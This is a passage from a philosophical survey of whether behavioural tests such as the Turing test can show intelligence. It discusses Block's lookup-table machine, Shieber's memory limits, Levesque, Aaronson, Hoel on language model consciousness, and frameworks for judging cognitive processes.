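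This reply works against a definition of thinking, but not everyone who trusts the Turing test is defining thinking. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already described a machine of this kind in 1956, as a problem for Turing's definition of thinking. It looked up its response to each situation, including everything that had happened so far, in what they called a dictionary. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, objects that Turing never gave a definition. As a definition, "whatever plays the game well thinks" would have to be true in every possible world, but Turing needed it to be true only in the actual world, where such a lookup table can't exist.

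Block did suggest that a similar machine might be feasible. People misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine with a smaller set of trees and some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people do. But he offered little support for this beyond "technical ingenuity being what it is", and he admitted that such tricks only postpone when the table becomes too big.

### Borrowed intelligence

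Block thought the conversation machine's intelligence was really its programmers', but he denied that this is true of every program. He argued that if engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, the intelligence is the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'. But when the conversation machine makes a pun, it is repeating one that a particular programmer thought of.

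Another objection was that he was merely giving "intelligent" a new meaning. We normally judge intelligence by what people can do, and he had added a condition about their insides. Block replied with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly against both. He has Black against one and White against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, waits for the second's answer, and plays that against the first. In effect, the grandmasters are playing each other. When we find this out, we stop thinking that Jones is a genius, and we haven't changed what we mean by the word. (The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that the story was true.)

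The story shows that a performance can mislead us, but Ryle could accept that. Jones would be helpless against a single opponent, so a further behavioural test would reveal that he lacks the ability he seemed to have. In this he is like Pietro with his earpiece. Block needed a case of real ability without intelligence, and the conversation machine has no weakness like Jones's during its hour of conversation.

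Block gives better grounds in a note to the paper, where he says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. In that case no team would have written the replies, so the machine would not be echoing anybody. Block considers it unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". The objection is now to how the machine produces its replies rather than to their origin, and only that kind of objection can support a processing constraint.

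Block says the machine's processing lacks "richness", which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He wished he could say more, but he didn't think his argument required it, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better definition. That is reasonable when the case is as clear as a paper clip, but a tester judging a system somewhere between a lookup table and a person would need to know how much richness is enough, and of what kind.

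Critics also asked what Block would say if human beings turned out to be machines of this sort. He wasn't sure. If "intelligence" refers to whatever processing humans have, he would have to admit that his machine was intelligent. But he compared the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can agree that God would then exist and still be an atheist. Humans are not in fact such machines, since nobody long ago recorded your response to an argument you have only just heard and put it in your brain. Another of Block's notes goes further and suggests that searching a list falls below the minimum that the word "intelligence" requires, even if humans do nothing else. He needs this stronger claim to show that lookup is unintelligent in itself, and it rests mainly on intuition.

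### Longer tests

Block argued that making the length of the test random would not rule out a prepared table, even though the team has to know how long the test will last. People have a limit too. Few could pass a Turing test that lasted ninety years, and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred. A team could in principle prepare a table for any length that people can manage.

Any finite table will fail a long enough test. A judge who suspects a one-hour table can keep talking into the second hour. This works against a particular machine but not against the definition, because another table would cover two hours. Block even imagined programmers who keep extending the conversations for ever, without seeing what the judge types, so that the tape never runs out.

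A defender of the definition can say that people and tables stop for different reasons. Linguists claim that we have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, and that only things like boredom, limited memory and death prevent us from using it. In the same idealised sense we, unlike the table, could probably pass a Turing test of any length. Block agreed. But describing this capacity requires a theory of process, because we have to separate the mechanisms that handle language from memory and motivation, then say what those mechanisms would do if memory and motivation never interfered. Anyone who defends the definition this way has accepted that behaviour alone doesn't settle the question.

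### Whether the fault lies in what the machine says

In *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed that Block's machine is unintelligent, but argued that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processes. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*, he said that we can tell it lacks intelligence because it can reproduce only the answers that people gave it in advance. If they had given it unintelligent answers, it would have answered unintelligently. The judge is fooled because he doesn't know this. On this view, Block's example supports a kind of behaviourism.

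Ben-Yami is right that when we find out how an impostor works, we usually also learn about something it can't do, as we did with Pietro and Jones. But if we ask what the machine would have said with worse answers on its tape, we are asking about a machine with a different tape. Block's definition keeps the machine the same and varies only what the judge says, and the replies are then always sensible. During the hour, the machine can have the same input-output function as an intelligent speaker, so that function can't show that only one of them is intelligent. The claim that the machine only reproduces stored answers describes how it gets from a question to a reply.

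Nobody gave the machine formed by accident any answers, so Ben-Yami would have to say that the answers were already inside it before the conversation began, which is a claim about its internal workings.

Ben-Yami's replacement for behaviourism is broader than the objection suggests. He told Marshall that the criteria for what someone thinks include more than behaviour, but must be public or capable of being made public. Anyone could make a tape of stored conversations public by opening the machine. If the tape is allowed as evidence, Ben-Yami can reach the right verdict about the machine, but he would be using information that a behavioural test does not score.

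### Whether the table could be a mind

McDermott thinks people have been too quick to call the table unintelligent, and he sets three ground rules for discussing it.

His first rule is that the table must be exhaustive. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A full tree needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer would be tempted to store the name in a slot and use one branch for all of them. McDermott forbids this, because a program with enough such devices is no longer a table, and nobody has shown that a few simple ones would be enough to pass. He calculates that even if the judge may type only 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words, there are about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. For fifty exchanges he puts the size of the tree at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. (His own figures give something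 nearer 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but neither tree would fit in the universe.)

This rule corrects a common misuse of Block's argument that an unintelligent machine could pass a behavioural test in principle. The argument does not support the conclusion that a crude chatbot would fool a careful judge if it had a longer list of tricks.

McDermott's second rule is that no team of sentient beings may have created the table by acting out the conversations. If an actor answered the judge directly while pretending to be Aunt Bertha, everyone would call it cheating. A vast crowd of actors could instead record a reply to every possible next remark before the judge speaks. They could then work two remarks ahead, then three, until they had recorded the entire tree before the conversation started. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the cheating stops, so he regards the finished tree as a delayed message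 from the actors. However, once the tree is finished, the actors no longer need to hear anything the judge says, which was Block's distinction between the table and the radio. McDermott also accepts that the rule does not exclude Block's accidental machine.

The third rule is to leave open the possibility that a computer program could model everything about a person's mind except, perhaps, conscious experience. Suppose such a program models Aunt Bertha. It reads a remark, works out a reply using its store of knowledge, updates the store and waits for the next remark. McDermott then transforms the program as an optimising compiler would, rewriting the code to run faster without changing its output.

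1. Because the judge can type only finitely many different remarks, the compiler replaces "read a remark and react to it" with a separate branch for each one.
2. Within each branch, both the remark and the store of knowledge are now fixed. The compiler can therefore work out the reply beforehand and replace all the reasoning with an instruction to print it.
3. It repeats this for the next remark in every branch, and goes on until the hour would be over.

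The result is the lookup table, a gigantic list of instructions for what to print after each possible series of remarks. It no longer has a separate store of knowledge, because the list already contains every effect that store could have had on the conversation. McDermott asks at what stage the program stopped being intelligent. He can find no plausible one, so he concludes that if the model had mental states, the table has them too. He thinks we resist this conclusion because we imagine a clerk looking things up and notice that the clerk understands nothing, when we should be comparing a person with the whole table.

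A gradual change can still be a real one. Ben-Yami makes this point about vague words in the same interview, where he says that childhood ends over many days although no single day ends it. The compiler also in effect has to run the part of the model that generates replies to find out what Aunt Bertha would say in each branch. If the model has mental states, it has them during compilation, in every possible conversation. The finished table records the results. McDermott describes the transformations as mindless, but by his third rule the model they run may have a mind. If it does, a sentient being has acted out all the conversations, and his second rule disqualifies the table.

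The compiler guarantees only that the output stays the same. Someone who thinks only output matters will agree that the table is as intelligent as the model, and Block has no independent proof that they are wrong. But someone who accepts psychologism will say that the compiler kept the input-output function and discarded the process. McDermott's argument therefore shows that the table's lack of intelligence is less obvious than most people assume, but not that the table is intelligent.

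### Martians and simulators

Block agreed with Dummett that a processing constraint shouldn't exclude a creature just because it works differently from us, and he gave his own example involving Martians. We meet them and find that they behave just as humans do. We trade with them, enjoy their films and write for their journals. Then psychologists from both planets discover that the underlying mechanisms are very different, as if two engineers had made different design choices throughout. One engineer's machine might draw inferences directly from English sentences, for example, while the other's first translates them into an artificial language with simpler rules. Block said that denying the Martians' intelligence on these grounds would be "crude human chauvinism".

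According to psychologism, at least one kind of process can't produce intelligent behaviour, but many others may, including ones unlike ours. Block imagined an objector asking why our intelligence should be any better than the "shmintelligence" that other systems might have and we lack. He answered that merely differing from us doesn't make a system unintelligent. The lookup table isn't intelligent because its processing is so poor, whereas the Martians' processing is not.

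Even if intelligent systems need not have a kind of processing in common, the unintelligent systems that pass might all run very simple processes on enormous memories. The definition could then exclude them by requiring that a system avoid an exponential search. Block doubted that any such requirement would exclude every unintelligent system, and he described three more devices to show why.

The first device starts with the position and velocity of every elementary particle in your body, calculates how they will move, and makes a robot act accordingly. The second does the same with a theory of your neurons, and the third with a theory of your psychology. None of them needs a list of ready-made answers, and each could continue for years by solving the same equations repeatedly. Block said that when you do philosophy, the first device is computing the paths of particles in order to mimic you,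 not doing philosophy itself.

He called these devices only "arguably" unintelligent and gave part of an argument about the third. In it, the robot's computer is replaced with a tiny man who knows only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, that describes your psychology. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, a mechanism gives the man a description of the sound. The man deduces from the manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and gets the robot's voice box to make it, without understanding the question or the answer.

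This is much less convincing than the table. The simulators do a huge amount of processing, so Block can't object that it is elementary, and the second follows the organisation of your brain neuron by neuron. Anyone who thinks cognition depends on organisation could reasonably call it intelligent. Block himself warned that intuitions about little people in machines are easy to manipulate. The philosopher William Lycan had pointed out that if you were the size of a molecule inside somebody's brain, you would see other molecules bouncing about and might find it absurd that this had anything to do with experience.

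In a note, Block says that a device like the one with the little man is unintelligent because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. That sounds like a positive requirement. It would have to be loose enough for the Martians to meet, but Block doesn't say how close the match must be.

Block concluded that the unintelligent devices that could pass probably share no interesting type of processing, just as the intelligent ones need not share one. His constraint therefore excludes the lookup table but doesn't ensure that findings about one of the remaining systems will hold for the others. Humans and Martians would both satisfy it, yet a drug or an injury that affects human reasoning might affect Martian reasoning differently. A tester who learns that a system passed without a lookup table still doesn't know whether it works like a human, and so doesn't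 know which findings about humans apply to it.

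## The view that limits on memory and time do the ruling out

Block was refuting a definition, so an imaginary machine was enough. But someone who wants to know how a real system passed a long enough test can rule out a lookup table without looking inside the system, because the table would be too large to fit in the universe. Passing would then be evidence about the system's process, and the test would not need a separate processing constraint.

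### Avoiding the explosion or postponing it

Dennett urged Block to amend the definition of intelligence to include the limit. In the wording Shieber quotes, a system must produce its sensible responses "in a way that averts exponential explosion of search". Growth is exponential when each extra step multiplies the work instead of adding to it. If a judge could make any of a thousand remarks at each turn, a table would need a thousand replies for the first turn, a million for the second and a billion for the third.

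Block answered that anyone who accepts the amendment has accepted his own view, psychologism, because the amendment is a condition on how a system produces its behaviour. He also thought that no behavioural test could check whether a system meets that condition.

He also saw a dilemma in the word "averts". The machine he had suggested, with smaller trees and added tricks, would only postpone the exponential explosion. If the definition requires a system to avoid the explosion altogether, it excludes this machine, but it may exclude people too. Human conversations are always limited in length, and nobody knows whether the brain's methods would work for ever or eventually fail. If postponing the explosion is enough, the definition admits any bag of tricks that works for as long as a person can talk.

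Shieber restated the amendment. He pointed out that the storage in Block's machine grows exponentially, and that people object to the machine because it has memorised everything. On his "compact conception", a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Dowe and Hajek, whose proposal McDermott describes, would similarly require a program to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress what it knows about the world. A tester could enforce that rule by measuring the program, but Shieber argued that the conversation alone can provide the same assurance.

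### Proof by questioning

To show this, he borrowed the idea of an interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced into computer science in 1985. An ordinary proof is a written argument that someone else checks. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a prover random questions until she is convinced, and she can calculate the small chance that she is wrong.

Shieber's example uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. The prover claims that two graphs are truly different, so that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. The graphs have thousands of dots, and the verifier can't check the claim herself. Instead, they do the following:

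1. She tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs and keeps the result secret.
2. She shuffles the dots of that graph, keeping their connections, and shows him the shuffled copy.
3. He tells her which graph it came from.

If the graphs are different, a prover with enough computing power will always be right. If they are the same, the copy could have come from either, and he can only guess. A guesser survives one round half the time, but twenty rounds only about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, the verifier can be confident that the graphs are different without seeing how the prover gets his answers.

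Shieber extended this reasoning from facts to capacities. If 75 of a hundred darts thrown at random at a partly red board land on red, then red is very unlikely to cover less than half of the board. Here the board represents every series of remarks a judge could make, and red represents those the system would handle sensibly. A system has the general capacity if it would handle at least half of them, and a judge accepts it if it handles at least three quarters of a random sample of *k*. The chance of accepting a system that lacks the capacity is then less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a sample of 100 and about 1 in 140 million for a sample of 300.

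The calculation supports a claim about unasked questions only if they fall within the range the judge draws from. Real judges don't choose their questions at random. Shieber says that a judge who follows up on earlier answers can do better than a random one, but a judge who keeps to a single topic learns only about that topic. His example is the "cooked demo", in which the questioner asks only what the program's builders prepared it for. The transcript looks just like one from a real test, so he recommends asking the questions yourself.

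### How long a table can last

A machine that relies on memory has to store answers to a large share of everything a judge might say, because nobody knows in advance which questions the judge will ask. Storing answers to only the questions actually asked would take little space.

Suppose the judge's remarks carry *r* bits of information a second, where a bit is a choice between two equally likely alternatives. After *t* seconds, there are 2^(*rt*) different things the judge may have said, and the table needs at least one bit of storage for each. If the machine can store only *S* bits, then

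2^(*rt*) ≤ *S*, and so *t* ≤ log₂(*S*) / *r*

A longer test will exhaust the table. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of *S*, doubling the storage adds only 1/*r* seconds.

For *r*, Shieber assumed that English carries about one bit per letter, or five per word, and that people speak about 200 words a minute, which gives 16.7 bits a second. For *S*, he imagined storing a bit in every cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the scale below which storing information would create a black hole. The universe would then have room for about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. The logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ to base 2 is about 664, so the table would last 664/16.7, or 40 seconds. Doubling its size would add 0.06 seconds. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would run out after about four minutes.

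A partial table that covered a millionth of the possible remarks would extend the conversation by only 1.2 seconds, and it would fail with almost every judge. The time the machine spends talking does not count towards the limit, because the table needs only one reply at each point. A conversation in which the judge and the machine talk for equal amounts of time could therefore last about twice as long, but this is still far short of the hour in Block's example.

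*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014) accounts for the time needed to consult the memory. Nothing travels faster than light, so a table the size of the universe would take billions of years to search. With slightly different figures for the universe, the formula limits the test to 36.6 seconds. But storage more than 36.6 light-seconds away can't affect a test of that length, so it can be left out. The smaller sphere that remains holds enough memory for a test of 27.2 seconds. Repeating the step lowers the limit to 27.1 seconds, where it settles, and the limit no longer depends on the size of the universe.

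| Memorising machine | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| As big as the universe, ignoring travel time | 36.6 seconds |
| As big as travel time allows | 27.1 seconds |
| As big as the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| A mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| A mile in radius, with a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Only the last row has a density that Shieber considered at all reasonable, and 5.6 seconds is long enough for about nineteen words.

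Shieber answered Block's suggestion that matter might be infinitely divisible by citing the holographic principle, a result from research on quantum gravity. Under this principle, a region's surface area sets the maximum information it can contain, however finely its matter divides. The limit then falls to about 18 seconds.

Shieber claimed only that memorising machines are no reason to deny that anything that passes is intelligent. He didn't claim to have shown that it is. His calculation applies to machines with a stored answer to everything. It doesn't cover Block's smaller trees with added tricks, though nobody has shown that these would be enough to pass.

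### Adding twenty numbers

A simple task makes it easier to see what must replace a table. The philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a book that tells him which Chinese characters to write in reply to any message in Chinese. His replies satisfy Chinese speakers, although he understands no Chinese. Some critics said that the man and the book together understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and still not understand the language. Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, objected that this depends on what the book contains. Since nobody knows what a book for Chinese would contain, he considered books for addition.

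In Levesque's version, the person in the room can't add. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and ask for the totals, which the person looks up in Book A. The book has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for twenty levels, with the total printed at the end. Someone who finds totals this way is not adding. But the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Levesque thought about 10²⁰ entries was the most a real device could store, and a random list would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of being among them.

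Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque says that a person who learns Book B has learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition.

Book C is harder to classify, because whether using a lookup table amounts to adding depends on the task as well as the table. The book comes with a device that stores the total of every pair of ten-digit numbers (10²⁰ entries), and the person uses it to add each number on the list to a running total. Levesque counts this as adding, despite its heavy reliance on lookup, because it is the school method in base ten billion instead of base ten. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the device would give the answer in one step, and its user wouldn't need to know how to add.

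Levesque argues that once a task is too big for a table, the only way to do it is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. We would call any such procedure addition, however odd it was. Multiplication already has an unusual method of this kind, which Karatsuba and Ofman published in 1962. It multiplies two *n*-digit numbers in about *n*^1.58 steps, while the school method takes about *n*². For thousand-digit numbers, that is roughly 57,000 steps instead of a million. Both methods give the same products, so a tester who has ruled out tables still doesn't know which method someone uses.

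Levesque then asks why conversation should be easier to fake than a sum. One reason is that a sum has a single right answer, whereas a judge in a conversation will accept many replies. This leeway, which exact arithmetic doesn't allow, could let a process produce acceptable conversation without doing what people do. Levesque admits that "we can only wave our hands" about the book for Chinese.

### Why the rate of growth matters

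In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that philosophers should pay attention to how fast the resources needed for a task grow with the size of the problem. He explains that computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if the resources it needs are polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*², and inefficient if they grow exponentially, like 2^*n*. When *n* is 10, *n*² is 100 and 2^*n* is 1,024. When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000, but 2^*n* has 31 digits.

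He considers this distinction more useful than two others. The difference between *n* steps and 2*n* steps may depend on details of the machine, and the difference between finite and infinite is too coarse because it ignores how much harder it can be to find a solution than to check one. People who reject evolution sometimes compare it to a tornado assembling an airliner in a junkyard. Given enough tornadoes, that would happen, but the number required grows exponentially with the number of parts, while simulated evolution often solves problems in a number of steps that grows only polynomially.

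Aaronson allows two people a generous 10²⁰ bits of conversation before one decides that the other is conscious. A table of all such conversations would be finite, so a program that passes the Turing test exists in the mathematical sense. The common claim that no computer could ever pass is therefore false unless it means that passing would take too much time or memory.

Aaronson also describes a reply to Searle. Critics say that to explain how a compact program could pass, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Two programs could then have the same input-output function with only the compact one being sentient, because of its compactness. Aaronson finds this idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it.

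The critics' supposition is plausible, but nobody has derived it from the size of the table. Shieber's calculation shows that a full table is too big, but it doesn't show what a smaller program must contain. Aaronson stresses how hard it is to prove even a lower limit on the memory or time a program would need to pass the test.

The growth rate isn't a perfect guide either. Aaronson notes that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^*n* steps is exponential, yet much faster in practice than one taking *n*^10000. A process of the first kind could sustain any conversation people could have. It would only postpone the explosion, as in the second half of Block's dilemma, but its growth rate alone would be a poor reason to call it unintelligent.

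### A table in place of a language model

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses lookup tables to argue that language models are not conscious. He begins with how to test a theory of consciousness. The theory predicts a system's experiences from its internal workings, and the experimenter separately infers those experiences from the system's reports and behaviour. If the predictions and inferences keep disagreeing, the theory is false.

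If the system is replaced with another that has the same input-output function but works differently, the experimenter's inference stays the same. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches the inference, and Hoel counts the theory as refuted. If no such replacement could change the prediction, the theory adds nothing to what the behaviour already suggested, and Hoel calls it trivial.

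For language models, Hoel describes a chain of replacements. By a mathematical theorem, a neural network with a single layer between input and output can imitate the model as closely as we like if that layer is wide enough. A lookup table can then replace that network. Hoel argues that a lookup table could count as conscious only under a trivial theory. Any other theory on which the model is conscious would have to rely on some property that disappears along the chain, and the replacements would refute it. He concludes that today's language models are not conscious.

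Hoel thinks the argument may not apply to people, because they learn continually and a fixed table can't replace a system whose responses change. But a table like Block's, which lists whole histories of inputs, could imitate a learner for a limited time. Hoel excludes such tables, arguing that a system that receives its history along with each input has a different input-output function.

The blogger julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, calculated the size of the table for Pythia-12B, a fairly small language model that reads up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,688. The model takes up about 40 gigabytes, while its table would need about 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes. Nobody could build the table, so nobody could observe its behaviour or infer anything from it. The blogger adds that anyone who sees a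 real machine behave like a modern language model can conclude that it has some complex internal structure, much as Shieber concluded that a machine that passes has not memorised its answers.

In a response printed below the post, Hoel said that a replacement need not be buildable. He argued that if someone described a machine that would refute general relativity, physicists could not save the theory by saying that the machine was too big. He added that the table is only the last in a series of replacements. The single-layer network may be no easier to build, though, because the theorem doesn't guarantee a manageable width.

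Another version of Hoel's argument avoids the problem of storing a table by replacing the model with the shortest program that calculates the same function. Such a program always exists, and it can't be longer than the model's own program. But the shortest program might take far too long to answer.

Hoel is right that a theory about all systems has consequences for systems nobody can build. But his argument also requires the experimenter to draw the same conclusion from the lookup table's behaviour as from the model's. Someone who treats behaviour as evidence, as Moor did, would withdraw the conclusion on learning that the replies came from a table, and the theory and the evidence would then agree. Memory limits support this approach because they make it reasonable to trust a long conversation unless someone discovers that a table produced it, which in practice nobody will.

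### What still fits in memory

A limit on size doesn't exclude every cheat. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other, as Jones did with his grandmasters' moves. The program needs almost no storage, and both judges have a sensible conversation. A tester can exclude it only by controlling whom the system can contact.

A long test isn't always safe from memorisation either. Suppose an exam has fifty questions, each drawn at random from a published list of 10,000. There are 10²⁰⁰ possible exams, as many as the lists of numbers in Levesque's room, but a candidate needs to memorise only 10,000 answers, because the answer to one question doesn't depend on the others. If each question has four options, the answers take up 2.5 kilobytes. A language model whose training data included the list could also pass from memory. The table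 grows exponentially only when the right response depends on many inputs together, as it does in a long sum or a conversation that refers back to what the judge said earlier.

New questions and unplanned follow-ups can rule out recitation. If a system still passes, a tester can expect it to do about as well on other questions from the same range. But processes as different as A and B in the earlier calculation could both fit on a laptop, so the tester can't use a limit on memory to determine which one the system runs.

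## The view that a test needs an account of the process it is looking for

In the earlier calculation, the tester could choose a useful second test only by knowing where process B would fail. Without that knowledge, a tester can only add questions and hope that some of them cover cases where the two processes differ.

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, compares AI testing with psychology between 1913 and the late 1950s, when behaviourists accepted only observable behaviour as scientific evidence. Psychologists could explain much more once they asked about internal processes again. Konigsberg would keep behavioural tests, but he thinks even better ones can't by themselves show that a system reasons or understands, because those are claims about how it gets its answers. Anyone who agrees has to say which ways of getting an answer count as reasoning. Some proposals require the same steps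 that people take, while others require only a loosely similar process.

### The steps people take

Pylyshyn's strong equivalence is the strictest standard. It requires two systems to have the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, his term for the basic operations that a system performs without breaking them down further. Suppose two machines do long multiplication. One finds the product of two digits in a single step, while the other finds it by repeated addition. They work through the same columns in the same order and always give the same answers, but they aren't strongly equivalent, because their basic operations differ.

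A psychologist who wants to explain mental arithmetic needs a standard like this, because the steps people take are what the psychologist is trying to explain. The standard is far too strict for a tester who only wants to know whether a system can multiply. Pylyshyn knew that a modeller can ask for too much as well as too little. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener had joked in 1945 that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Pylyshyn said in 1979 that with no restrictions on a model we get only "the functionalism of the Turing machine", while with every possible restriction we reproduce a whole human being.

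Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, quote both remarks and look for a point in between. They designed LAPITHS as a framework for checking claims that an AI model works like a human mind because it behaves like one. (Their first target was Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments.) Part of the framework is a score for structure, which the scorer works out as follows:

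1. Choose a theory of how people do the task.
2. List the mechanisms that the theory requires and give each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Give the system 1 for each mechanism it has and 0 for each one it lacks, even if it behaves as though it had it.

If *wᵢ* is the weight of a mechanism and *sᵢ* is the 1 or 0, the score is

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *wₖsₖ*

Da Pelo and colleagues applied this to the two-step task, a game in which a player's first choice leads to one place 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time. The player then makes a second choice there, which may win a reward, and the chances of winning drift during the game. They took four requirements from research on how people play. A player must adjust its estimate of an option's value after each result (weight 1/3) and work out the value of a first choice from where it is likely to lead (1/3). It must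 also keep the relevant information in memory until the reward arrives (1/6), and that memory must hold only about three or four items, as a person's does (1/6).

A system that met the first three requirements would score 5/6, losing a sixth because its memory was too good. That deduction is fair if the test is meant to measure whether the system plays as people do, because people plan less when something else is taking up their memory, and a system with unlimited memory would not. But it would be a strange reason to deny that the system can plan.

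Half of the overall score comes from structure, a quarter from the range of tasks a system can do, and a quarter from how closely its performance matches people's. Da Pelo and colleagues say that performance shouldn't make up for missing mechanisms, but a system with none of the mechanisms would still score about 0.5 if it did everything else perfectly. The structural score is more informative on its own, as long as the reader remembers that it measures agreement with one theory of human beings.

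### A cluster of eight abilities

In *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, Buckner wanted an account of cognition that could apply to species with very different brains. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have long tried to distinguish cognition from reflexes, imprinting and simple conditioning. Buckner reviewed their tests and identified eight kinds of flexibility that psychologists use them to detect.

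| Kind of flexibility | What the animal can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context-sensitivity | Respond to one cue differently in different settings | On hearing an eagle alarm, vervet monkeys in the treetops run out of the tree, while those in bushes move into deeper cover |
| Speed | Learn quickly, especially on new problems | Monkeys that had chosen between many pairs of objects came to master each new pair almost effortlessly |
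| Class formation | Sort things into members and non-members, not by overall likeness | Pigeons trained on several triangles showed a sharp drop in responses to other shapes, while pigeons trained on one showed a gradual decline |
| Higher-order and abstract learning | Learn relations such as "same" and "different" | Pigeons that could tell identical icons from sets with an odd one out could also do it with icons they had never seen |
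| Multi-modality | Combine information from different senses | Horses watched a companion leave, and looked sooner and longer if they then heard another horse's call from that direction |
| Inhibition | Drop or reverse a learned response when circumstances change | The experimenter swaps the rewarded and unrewarded options and sees how well the animal adapts |
| Monotonic integration | Arrange things in order along a scale | Having learned to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, an animal chooses B over D |
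| Expectation generation and monitoring | Form expectations and notice when they fail | Rooks looked longer at pictures of an object floating in mid-air than at pictures of it resting on a platform |

Several of these tests have more demanding versions. Vervets learn to ignore a monkey that keeps giving false snake alarms, and they still ignore it when it switches to a different-sounding call for the same danger. For inhibition, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson imagined a cat in a looking-glass world, where its food bowl moves away as the cat walks towards it and comes closer as the cat retreats. A cat that approaches the bowl because it wants food and believes that walking there will get it should learn to walk away from it instead.

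An animal need not show all eight, but one or two are not enough. For example, animals can learn very quickly to avoid a taste that made them sick. Buckner doesn't count this as cognitive, because such learning connects little besides tastes and nausea, and the animal seems unable to suppress it quickly.

Buckner's theory is that the eight go together for a reason. He draws on an account of natural kinds, associated with the philosopher Richard Boyd, as clusters of properties held together by a causal mechanism. He compares cognition to metal. Gold, iron and lithium differ in many ways, but all tend to be shiny and to conduct heat and electricity, because their atoms have outer electrons of a similar kind. Differences in the same electron structure also explain why mercury is liquid at room temperature. Similarly, a rat's mental map and a crow's ability to put things in order could be different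 processes that share a more abstract mechanism. He sees no reason why an artificial system couldn't have that mechanism too, though he expects such a system to be harder to build than people suppose.

If he is right, cognitive processes form a class with inductive unity. Someone who had seen an animal show five of the kinds of flexibility on the list could expect it to show the other three, along with abilities not yet on the list.

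A review by Louis Lefebvre and Daniel Sol, which Buckner cites, provides some evidence for this. It found that tool use, innovation, imitation and reversal learning tend to correlate across bird and mammal species. If these abilities depended on separate mechanisms that competed for the body's resources, some should come at the expense of others, but such trade-offs seem to be rare.

Correlations can't show that a single mechanism is responsible, though. One candidate is the hippocampus and the regions around it, which seem to specialise in learning how stimuli relate to one another. Birds have a counterpart of the hippocampus, and octopuses and bees have structures that some researchers consider similar. But the size of the hippocampus accounts for only 11.5% of the variation in cognitive abilities, far less than measures of the whole cortex. The other candidate is a pattern of connections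 that many different brain networks might share, but nobody has identified it. Buckner calls the research on correlations inconclusive and claims only that there are grounds for optimism.

### How tests and models correct each other

Buckner rejects two simpler ways of defining cognition. The first defines it by a list of tests, so that anything that passes counts as cognitive, regardless of how it passes. The second defines it by a style of model, such as rules and symbols or a network of links. But a modeller can describe almost any reasonable inference in any of these styles, so a tester who relies on them has nothing in particular to look for.

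He would use tests and models to correct each other:

1. Researchers collect the behaviour that they want to explain as a result of cognition.
2. They propose a small set of capacities that would produce it.
3. They check whether animals that have the capacities for some of the tests tend to pass the others too.
4. If so, they develop a model of a mechanism that would explain why the capacities go together.
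5. They may then find that one capacity depends on a different mechanism. They drop it from the cluster and use the revised cluster to improve the model.

Cognition is whatever kind of mechanism this procedure would eventually arrive at. Standard behavioural tests reveal cognition "only when constrained by specific models" of how systems produce the behaviour. Without a model, a tester who sees an animal pass has no reason to expect one further ability rather than another.

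He illustrates this need with a dispute about backward blocking. An animal learns that a light and a tone together bring food, and then that the light alone does. When the experimenter later presents the tone alone, the animal responds to it less. One explanation is that the animal has worked out that the light was the real cause of the food.

At first, associative learning seemed unable to explain this. In associative models, an animal strengthens or weakens links between things that occur together. The older models could change a cue's links only when the cue was present, and the tone was absent from the second stage. Later modellers accounted for the result by using the earlier pairing of the light and the tone.

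Supporters of the cognitive explanation answered with a harder version, which has three cues:

1. A and X together bring food.
2. X and B together bring food.
3. B alone brings nothing.
4. The experimenter presents A.

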